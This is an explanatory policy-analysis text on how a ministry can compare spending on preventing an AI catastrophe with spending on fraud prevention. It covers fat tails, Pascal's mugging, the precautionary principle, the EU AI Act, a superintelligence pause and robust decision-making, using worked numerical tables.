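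Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments will act on such valuations. The test case is asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3bn to reduce the ten-year risk to its population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75m each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5m. Voters may find small probabilities hard to judge, or countries may hope that others will pay. The asteroid spending suggests that a cost-benefit result alone will not persuade governments, though it doesn't show what they ought to spend.

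### Losses with no upper limit

A harm has an expected value only if its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, add up to a finite total. Suppose a loss of €10bn has a 10% chance, and every tenfold increase in the loss makes it ten times less likely. A loss of €100bn then has a 1% chance, a loss of €1 trillion has a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each level adds €1bn to the expected loss, so the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops counting. Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed. If every tenfold increase instead made the loss a hundred times less likely, the levels would add €1bn, €100m, €10m and so on, and the total would stay below €1.12bn.

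In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how ignorance can produce this problem. Analysts who estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary may have underestimated the spread, so they should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than a bell curve would. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra euro becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these conditions, there is no limit to what society should give up today to secure a little consumption in the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

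William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra euro rises without limit. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite. Weitzman accepted that a real analysis needs some cap on the loss, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

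The ministry's figure of €2 trillion is such a cap. If the disaster would instead kill all 50 million people in the country, and each death were valued at €10m, the loss would be €500 trillion. The catastrophe programme would then match the fraud programme at a *p* of 0.004%, far below every expert's estimate. A ministry should therefore show its results for several disaster sizes as well as several probabilities.

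An unlimited expected loss is also useless for triage. Pandemics and nuclear war may have fat tails too, and a ministry cannot rank them against AI if the theorem implies unlimited spending on all three. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not assess each one in isolation, because paying to prevent one leaves it poorer and changes the value of preventing the others. A society may be right to leave some catastrophes unaddressed even when preventing any one of them alone would pass a cost-benefit test.

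### Pascal's mugging

A very small probability multiplied by an enormous value can also dominate a ranking. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A campaigner could use the same argument on a ministry by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

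One reply is to cap how much any outcome can count, which also avoids the dismal theorem. Another is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result then depends on how officials divide up the risks. A government that ignored everything below one in a million could ignore a thousand separate dangers whose combined probability was nearly 0.1%. A third reply is that the probability should fall as the promised reward grows, since a liar can promise a large one as easily as a small one. This works against the mugger if the probability falls faster than the reward rises.

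Most estimates of AI catastrophe are too high for the comparison to apply. Even the sceptical forecasters described earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and Britain's risk register includes dangers with a likelihood below 0.2%. The comparison fits a small project that might lower the risk by one in a billion better. Governments fund measures with tiny individual effects, such as seat belts, but they install millions of them and can count the lives saved. They have no way to check whether a project changed the risk of a single event by one in a billion.

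The largest numbers in these arguments usually come from counting everyone who might live in the future. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, use such numbers to argue for much more spending on catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They maintain that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do. A ministry that counts only the country's present residents avoids the most extreme numbers, but it still has to estimate the risk and what its programmes achieve.

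### Shrinking speculative estimates

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against taking such calculations at face value. His essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* recommends combining each estimate with a prior, the value one would expect from a typical programme before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior.

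Suppose past programmes costing €0.5bn produced benefits of €1bn on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of €1bn. If both the past benefits and the errors in new estimates follow a bell curve, the weight on a new estimate is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of past benefits and *e* is the typical error of the estimate. The fraud estimate is €2bn. If its typical error is €0.5bn, it gets a weight of 80% and the adjusted benefit is €1.8bn. The catastrophe estimate is €2.18bn under the 90% and 10% weights. If its typical error is €6bn, it gets a weight of less than 3% and the adjusted benefit is €1.03bn. The fraud programme now wins clearly, although its original estimate was lower.

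A ministry that compares many rough estimates and funds the highest will tend to pick programmes whose benefits it has overestimated. The adjustment corrects this bias, but the adjusted figure depends heavily on the prior. Under a bell curve centred on €1bn, a benefit of €20bn is practically impossible, yet a few public programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, have been worth vastly more than the typical one. A prior that allowed for such successes would shrink the high estimate much less. Ordinary spending programmes may also be a poor guide to one that aims to prevent a catastrophe.

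If the experts' probabilities already account for how often alarming predictions fail, shrinking the estimate would correct for this twice. Shrinking can also raise an estimate. If *p* is 0.1%, the catastrophe programme's estimated benefit is €0.2bn, and the same adjustment would increase it to €0.98bn. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a reason to distrust a high estimate based on weak evidence, but it does not support ignoring speculative harms.

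### How official guidance treats catastrophic risk

Britain's HM Treasury gives officials little guidance on how to value a catastrophe. It tells them to consider "tail risks", rare outcomes with extreme costs such as a pandemic, "proportionately", and warns that ordinary confidence intervals often miss these risks. It also says that effects on national security generally cannot be valued in money. If the ministry's disaster falls under national security, the appraisal might describe much of the €2 trillion harm without giving it a monetary value.

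The UK government explains that a high allowance for catastrophic risk in the discount rate implies that society should consume more in the near term. That makes sense for a new road, which would be worth little after a catastrophe, but much less sense for a programme intended to prevent one, because expecting a disaster then lowers the value placed on preventing it.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a standard discount rate of 3% and a lower rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe shocks. Such projects pay off when people are poorest and extra resources matter most. The report's examples are pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. It does not list AI, but a programme against an AI catastrophe seems to fit the definition, though a department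 would have to persuade the Treasury of that in each case. The Treasury has published a formal response alongside the report (HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*, 2026).

Under these rates, €1bn of benefit in 30 years would count as €412m for an ordinary project and €640m for social insurance. Over the ministry's five years, the choice of rate makes little difference. If fraud losses are spread evenly and the disaster would come in the fifth year, the programmes have equal expected value at a *p* of 1.06% when both use the standard rate, and at 0.99% when the catastrophe programme uses the lower rate.

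American guidance has moved the other way on discounting. The White House budget office issued new rules for regulatory analysis in 2023, but withdrew them in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). EDGI, an environmental data group critical of the change, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the 2023 rules used a discount rate of 2%, while the 2003 rules use 3% and 7%. Preventing a $100bn loss 30 years from now is worth $55bn today at 2%, but $13bn at 7%. The restored rules do recommend break-even analysis when officials cannot put a number on a benefit.

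The British Treasury also restricts the kind of ranking the ministry wants to make. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) says that officials should use benefit-cost ratios only to compare ways of meeting the same objective, not to compare proposals with different objectives, such as reducing fraud and preventing a catastrophe. Under the 90% and 10% weights, those ratios are 4 and 4.36, and the small difference comes almost entirely from one disputed probability. The Treasury's rule prevents that difference from deciding the budget automatically, but ministers still have to divide the same €0.5bn. An appraisal can help them by stating that the programmes tie when *p* is 1% and showing which weights would put *p* above that.

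## Acting as a precaution before there is proof

A minister who cannot tell whether *p* is above or below 1% may still want to act against the disaster. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for people in this position. Under all of them, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The mildest requires nothing more, while the strictest bans the use of a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

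### Three versions of the principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the economist Alan Randall's general form of the principle: if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, governments should use a remedy stronger than R. Anyone who proposes a precaution therefore has to choose a threshold of evidence, a threshold of harm and a remedy.

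| Version | Threshold of harm | Threshold of evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Uncertainty justifies action | Any threat to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may be unproved | Take precautionary measures |
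| The proponent must prove safety | Any threat to health or the environment | The proponent, not the public, has to supply the evidence | Hold the activity back until the proponent meets a set standard |

The mildest version comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. An official who follows it cannot reject a programme to prevent loss of control over AI merely because nobody has proved that loss of control can happen. The official can still reject the programme for achieving too little for its cost, since the declaration covers only "cost-effective measures".

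The two stronger versions appear together in a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. They dropped the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken", and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. A government could accept the duty to act without reversing the burden of proof, for example by paying for its own safety tests.

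Normally a regulator has to show, to some standard, that a product is harmful before banning it. Reversing the burden means that the developer has to show, to some standard short of certainty, that the product is safe before selling it. This also changes who has a reason to look for evidence. A company that can sell a product until someone proves it harmful gains little by investigating its dangers, and public research does not reliably fill the gap. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that over two decades only about 3% of a €28.5bn EU research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their possible hazards.

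Neither text states the minimum evidence needed to justify precautions. The philosopher Hopster writes that a scenario must have a minimum of plausibility before governments take precautions against it. Another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". On the five-level scale of evidence described earlier, a government might require at least a laboratory demonstration of some part of the danger. Under that standard, it could take precautions against loss of control but not against a disaster supported only by an argument.

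### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when EU officials may use the principle. They must first identify a possible danger and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should take account of credible minority scientific views. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept, and officials may decide to do nothing. Precautions can also include funding research or warning the public.

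Measures have to meet several conditions:

- They must be proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response.
- They must treat comparable cases alike.
- They must be similar in scope to measures in related fields where the science is complete.
- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, though public health counts for more than economic considerations.
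- Officials must review the measures as the science develops, and may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

A measure stays in place for as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk still seems too high, with no fixed deadline for the review. This works for a chemical that laboratories can test within a few years. It works less well for advanced AI if Irving is right that several basic disputes will stay open until it is too late to change course, because a provisional measure could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Reviews also take up specialists' time, which is a real constraint for a ministry with few AI specialists, although the Commission writes, in discussing trade rules, that governments should not use budget constraints to excuse long delays in reviewing a measure.

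EU law already requires producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to show that their products are safe before selling them. The European Commission would extend this burden of proof to other products case by case, but rejects it as a general rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) similarly found that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

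### Precaution in the EU's AI Act

*AI Ethics*, an article from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, describes the EU's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle, but only some parts of the version the EU adopted in 2024 apply that principle.

The clearest example is the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or decide who gets into a school. According to Fry, a provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how likely they are both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Before putting the system on the market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and sign a declaration. It must repeat the assessment if the system changes substantially. Regulators do not have to show that a particular system has hurt anyone, so the burden of proof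 falls on the provider. However, the provider only has to prove that it has met the Act's requirements, which is easier than proving that the system will do no harm.

The bans are more mixed. The EU prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that predict crime from profiling alone. Fry explains that the EU bans such uses because they go against its values, for example by violating fundamental rights. Someone who opposes social scoring on principle would still oppose it if its effects were perfectly known, so the ban on it does not depend on uncertainty. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause "significant harm", a threshold like the one in the Rio Declaration.

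Loss of control falls mainly under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but they do not need a regulator's approval before release. This is closer to a duty to act under uncertainty than to a duty to prove safety first. In this respect, EU law is stricter about new food additives, which need approval before sale, than about new frontier models.

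### Why strong versions can forbid everything

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the Rio version of the precautionary principle as sensible but rejects the strong version, which requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that regulation creates risks of its own, so the strong version forbids both regulating and failing to regulate, along with every option in between.

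Regulation can create risks by taking away benefits. Long testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but some patients die waiting for a medicine that works. Regulation can also replace one danger with another, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. Its cost can also harm health by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7m to $50m, though researchers dispute both the figures and the mechanism.

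American limits on arsenic in drinking water show how these risks can conflict. In the worst case, the old limit might have led to more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed stricter limit would have cost over $200m a year and might have saved as few as six lives. If every $7m spent leads to one death, spending $200m could itself lead to almost 30. A strongly precautionary official would have to reject both limits, the old one because it might lead to 100 deaths and the new one because it might cause more deaths than it prevented.

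Sunstein thinks people miss this conflict because they look at one danger at a time, usually the most vivid or unfamiliar one. Policymakers could easily make the same mistake with AI. For example, if a government made banks prove that a new fraud-detection system was safe before using it, customers would have less protection from fraud while the banks gathered the proof.

A precautionary rule with very low thresholds cannot choose between two dangers that both exceed them. This objection does not show that precaution usually does more harm than good, which depends on how often precautions have gone wrong. Raising the threshold of evidence does not always help, because the harm from a precaution may be as well supported as the harm it is meant to prevent, as the philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel describes the result as a dilemma for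 the principle's defenders, since critics call its weak versions trivial and its strong versions incoherent.

### When the worst case should decide

One reply is to limit precaution to cases where the choice should depend on the worst possible outcome. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It needs no probabilities, but it is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields a benefit of 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

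In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice to say when maximin is reasonable:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is plainly better, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

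Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Many other rules would lead to the same decision, so a government cannot use the example to decide what to do when precaution is expensive. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where the disputed measures are expensive.

Steel's reply keeps the thresholds adjustable but requires the response to be proportional, which he defines as passing tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass. For example, giving antibiotics before surgery prevents infections but also helps resistant bacteria evolve. A rule against any practice that might seriously harm health would both require the antibiotics and forbid them, so it fails the consistency test. According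 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have officials choose the level of safety they want, then look for the lowest evidence threshold that avoids such a contradiction.

Sunstein has also proposed his own principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits much later. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he explains how to apply the idea when nobody can assign probabilities. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. If allowing a technology could bring either $2bn a year in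 net benefits or a net loss of $10m, banning it makes little sense. A ban would be much easier to defend if the possible loss were human extinction.

This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, so it avoids the charge of incoherence by giving up most of what made the strong principle distinctive. I think the change is worthwhile, because officials who ignore a precaution's downsides cannot compare it with other options.

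### A ban or pause on superintelligence

Senator Sanders has promised to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. The ban would be one of the most drastic precautions any government has taken, so it is a hard test for these rules.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson makes a maximin argument for regulating advanced AI, though not for banning it. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and cites California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. But catastrophe would have remained possible under SB 1047, so strict maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives no reason to prefer the bill to doing nothing. Tokson's argument needs a rule that favours making catastrophe less likely.

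A worldwide ban that worked would remove the worst case, but it might not meet Gardiner's conditions. Extinction is clearly unacceptable and nobody has reliable probabilities for it, but Gardiner also requires that people care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A ban on superintelligence alone would give up less, because people could keep using existing systems.

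Whether a ban on superintelligence passes Steel's consistency test depends on who enforces it. Suppose the rule is that governments must not take any step that credible evidence links to a global catastrophe. If one country stopped and a less careful rival built superintelligence first, the ban might lead to the catastrophe, and the same rule would count against it. This objection would be much weaker against an international pause that countries could verify. The pause would then have to pass the efficiency test, which it would fail if a less burdensome measure, such as licensing the largest training runs, protected people equally well.

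Invented numbers can help compare the consequences of error. Suppose superintelligence would save a million lives a year through better medicine, but might instead kill all eight billion people. A five-year pause would lead to five million deaths that better medicine would have prevented, and a century-long ban would lead to 100 million. The last column gives the break-even probability, calculated from lives instead of money.

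| Measure | Lives lost through delay | Cut in the probability of disaster | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year pause | 5 million | One tenth | 0.6% |
| Five-year pause | 5 million | One thousandth | 62.5% |
| Century-long ban | 100 million | Nine tenths | 1.4% |
| Century-long ban | 100 million | One tenth | 12.5% |

Even a low probability of disaster would justify an effective pause, but justifying an ineffective one would take a higher probability than most experts give. If a pause made disaster more likely by giving the lead to a less careful developer, no probability would justify it. Supporters of a pause therefore need evidence that it would work as much as they need evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

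A government could also reverse the burden of proof and allow superintelligence only once a developer had shown it to be safe. The developer would probably present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and can have AI write much of it. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain, predict and challenge the argument, but have not yet tried these tests. If nobody can understand a superintelligent system well enough to pass, the requirement amounts to a permanent ban, and a government should defend it on those terms.

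A temporary international pause, with research and regular review, does better on these tests than a permanent ban, though enforcement is its main weakness. It gives up less if the warning is false, and it meets the Commission's condition that precautions change with the evidence.

### The precautionary answer for the ministry

The ministry with €0.5bn faces a smaller version of the same problem, because neither of its programmes can rule out the disaster. If it runs neither programme, the worst case is €2 trillion of damage from the disaster and €20bn from fraud.

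| How the ministry spends €0.5bn | Total loss in the worst case | Cut in the chance of disaster if *p* is 0.1% | Cut if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | €2,018bn | None | None |
| All on catastrophe | €2,020bn | 0.01 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Half on each | €2,019bn | 0.005 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

The catastrophe remains possible under either programme, so it gives officials using strict maximin no basis for choosing between them. If they also count fraud losses, maximin favours the fraud programme, whose worst case is €2bn better. That would be a strange reason to choose it, since the rule takes no account of the catastrophe programme making the disaster less likely.

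The ministry can decide by following a rule to lower the chance of irreversible loss. Fraud victims can often recover or receive compensation, while a country might never recover from a €2 trillion disaster, so the whole €0.5bn would go to the catastrophe programme. The decision is the same whether *p* is 0.1% or 10%, so the ministry does not have to agree on a value for *p*, which it cannot do. But if *p* is 0.1%, the ministry gives up €2bn of prevented fraud for an expected benefit of €0.2bn.

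The rule also has no natural stopping point. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms that are up to 90% likely. If it spends whatever it can on the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the likely harms. Similarly, a ministry that found a second possible catastrophe, and then a third, would never fund the fraud programme. It could reserve part of the budget for demonstrated harms, or act only when the chance of disaster exceeds some limit, but applying that limit would require estimating *p* again.

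Reversing the burden of proof could ease the choice by making AI developers pay for some of the safety tests that the catastrophe programme would otherwise fund. The ministry could then spend more of the €0.5bn on fighting fraud, though it would still need its own specialists to check the developers' results.

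## Choosing policies that work across many futures

To rank by expected value, the ministry had to choose one average for *p*, while a rule of always lowering the chance of disaster left fraud victims with nothing. Robust decision-making (RDM) lets officials compare policies before they agree on *p*. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them.

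Researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which analysts make their best forecast and then find the best policy for it. Predict-then-act works well when forecasts are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or choose a policy that fails when the forecast turns out wrong.

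### The steps of an RDM analysis

Officials and analysts begin by agreeing on what the analysis will cover.

| What they list | In the ministry's example |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | The value of *p*, and how well each programme works |
| Policy levers | How to divide the €0.5bn |
| Causal relations | How spending changes fraud losses and the probability of disaster |
| Measures of success | Whether the expected benefit covers the €0.5bn cost |

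The analysts then test every policy in many futures, each a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of futures, but 27 are enough to show the idea. In this example, *p* is 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The catastrophe programme, if fully funded, cuts *p* by a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth, and the fraud programme prevents 10%, 5% or 1% of losses.

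| How the ministry spends €0.5bn | Futures in which it covers its cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | 18 of 27 | The fraud programme prevents only 1% of losses |
| All on catastrophe | 9 of 27 | The disaster is too unlikely, or the programme too weak, or both |
| Half on each | 21 of 27 | Both programmes would fail on their own |

Working out the last column is called scenario discovery. An official can do it by eye for 27 futures, but for thousands, analysts use an algorithm that searches for the few conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes. As with break-even analysis, officials learn what they would have to believe to reject a policy.

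The officials then revise the policies and run them again. Here the even split fails only if the fraud programme is nearly useless, so the ministry might look for a better fraud programme before arguing more about *p*. It should also check how narrowly the even split succeeds, because in six of its 21 successes the split is worth only €0.5bn to €0.6bn. Finally, the analysts search for futures outside their original set in which the preferred policy would fail.

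### A water plan tested on 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan. Lempert and colleagues describe a computer model that simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 futures, with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to meet its own targets.

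The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery traced the high costs to three of the six uncertain factors. Costs became a serious problem only if rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of water seeping into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected, all at the same time.

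RAND then tested a plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action whenever the gap grew too large. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more surplus water for dry years, which cut failures to 25. Adding every improvement RAND considered would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out.

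The fall from 120 failures to 25 was a model result, so it doesn't show that the region later had fewer shortages. Lempert and colleagues were also describing their own institute's work. They report that the analysis helped the agency win agreement even from people who doubted climate change, since those people could support the plan without accepting any particular climate forecast.

Another RAND study is closer to the AI problem because it concerned attacks larger than any on record. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if this would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of futures. The two that mattered most were the probability of an attack causing more than $40bn of losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later choose to cover. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded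 that the programme would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, which many people found unrealistic. RAND found that the programme would save money under almost any other assumption about Congress, so the answer depended more on this assumption than on a forecast of terrorism. Congress renewed the programme, though it might have done so without the study.

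American officials have used related methods to plan how to run the Colorado River's reservoirs after 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) compares the options by the range of futures in which each one meets its goals and the river flows in which it is likely to fail. For the final analysis, modellers ran each option on 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026). The draft, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warns that in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. Testing options against many futures can show that none of them works in the worst futures, and this could easily happen in an analysis of AI catastrophe. Officials then need new options or have to accept the danger.

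### Regret and good-enough results

RDM shows how policies perform but does not say which to choose. Two common rules compare results across futures without giving the futures probabilities.

Under minimax regret, the ministry measures how far each policy's result falls short of the best result available in each future, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under robust satisficing, it sets a standard for an acceptable result and looks for policies that meet it in as many futures as possible. Here the standard is that expected benefits must cover the €0.5bn cost. The table returns to the original example, in which only *p* is uncertain.

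| How the ministry spends €0.5bn | Regret if *p* is 0.1% | Regret if *p* is 10% | Largest regret | Covers its cost in both futures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | €0 | €18bn | €18bn | Yes |
| All on catastrophe | €1.8bn | €0 | €1.8bn | No |
| Half on each | €0.9bn | €9bn | €9bn | Yes |

If the ministry uses minimax regret, which guards against missing a huge benefit, it chooses the catastrophe programme, because it would lose at most €1.8bn of prevented fraud by doing so. If it uses the cost rule, which guards against wasting public money, it rejects that programme, because the programme is worth only €0.2bn if *p* is 0.1%. It would accept either the fraud programme or the even split instead.

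The conflict is smaller if the ministry can divide the money in any proportion. Under minimax regret, it would then put about 91% into the catastrophe programme, and the largest regret would fall to €1.64bn. The cost rule allows up to 83% for that programme. At that limit, the ministry would spend about €417m on catastrophe and €83m on fraud, and it would cover its cost in both futures. Its largest regret would be €3bn, a third of the figure for an even split. A ministry that cared about both waste and missed opportunities could reasonably choose this division, if benefits are proportional to funding.

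### Is "good enough" a sound rule?

RDM mostly concerns how to set out a decision, but its developers also tend to recommend robust satisficing as a rule for making one. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this rule makes sense in theory, because they find too little practical evidence to judge it by. The methods are young, and the policies take decades to play out. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, also lists more extensive evaluation of RDM's effectiveness as work still to be done.

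Choosing policies that work across many futures is appealing mainly because a policy chosen to fit one best guess may do very badly under other estimates that the evidence does not rule out. If the ministry's best guess for *p* were 0.5%, it would spend everything on fraud, and would give up €18bn of expected benefit if the true figure were 10%. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that rules based only on the most pessimistic estimate ignore all the moderate ones.

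That explains why a policy should do well under many estimates, but not why "good enough" should be the test. Officials could instead choose the policy that is best under the most estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this choice to an election in which each estimate has a vote. Suppose a catastrophe programme is best under 60 of 100 estimates and a fraud programme is best under the other 40. If someone proposes a second, slightly different catastrophe programme, the 60 votes may split evenly between the two, and the fraud programme wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so similar programmes don't take votes from each other. This matters in government because officials can divide almost any policy into several versions.

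Minimax regret has a related weakness, because an option's regret depends on which other options are being compared. Suppose someone suggests spending the €0.5bn on helping firms adopt AI. This would be worth €12bn if *p* is 0.1%, but only €1bn if *p* is 10%, because faster adoption would then make a disaster more likely. The largest regrets are then €18bn for fraud, €11.8bn for catastrophe, €10.9bn for the even split and €19bn for adoption. The ministry would switch from the catastrophe programme to the even split, even though it has rejected the new proposal and learned nothing about the old ones.

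Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, such as covering a programme's cost, to the regret measures that RDM analysts often use. The developers of RDM defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. But an outcome can be a catastrophe even if nobody could have avoided it. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, runaway warming makes the planet uninhabitable. Learning that this had become inevitable would reduce the regret to zero, but the outcome would be just as terrible.

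A fixed standard also has problems. The result depends on where officials set it. If benefits had to reach €1.5bn in both futures, only the fraud programme would pass, and if €0.2bn were enough, all three options would. The standard can also let through bad policies. A badly run fraud programme worth €0.6bn in both futures would cover its cost, even though the ministry could have one worth €2bn. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum, after which officials can discard any policy that another beats in every future. They don't settle whether some other voting method, with no standard, would work better.

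### How probabilities come back in

RDM can still depend on judgments much like the disputed probabilities its supporters say it avoids. Anyone who says that a policy "works in most futures" has to decide which futures to include and how much each one counts. Counting every future equally is much like treating them all as equally likely.

The ministry can see the effect by testing a large number of values of *p* between 0.1% and 10%. If it spaces them in equal steps, the catastrophe programme beats the fraud programme in 91% of the futures. If it spaces them in equal ratios, so that there are as many values between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the catastrophe programme wins in 50%. The analyst who chooses the spacing is in effect choosing a probability, even though both methods look neutral. The average value of *p* is about 5% with equal steps and 2.1% with equal ratios.

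Mogensen and Thorstad offer RDM's defenders a partial reply, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. The evidence about *p* may be too thin to make any exact figure correct, in which case counting the estimates that favour a policy is not the same as giving each one a probability of being right. The reply fails when analysts count futures rather than estimates, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

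Minimax regret doesn't require counting futures, but it is very sensitive to the most extreme future on the list. In the next table, the lowest *p* is always 0.1%, and the ministry chooses among its three original options.

| Highest *p* included | Largest regret, all on fraud | Largest regret, all on catastrophe | Largest regret, half on each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | €0.4bn | €1.8bn | €0.9bn | Fraud |
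| 2% | €2bn | €1.8bn | €1bn | Half on each |
| 10% | €18bn | €1.8bn | €9bn | Catastrophe |

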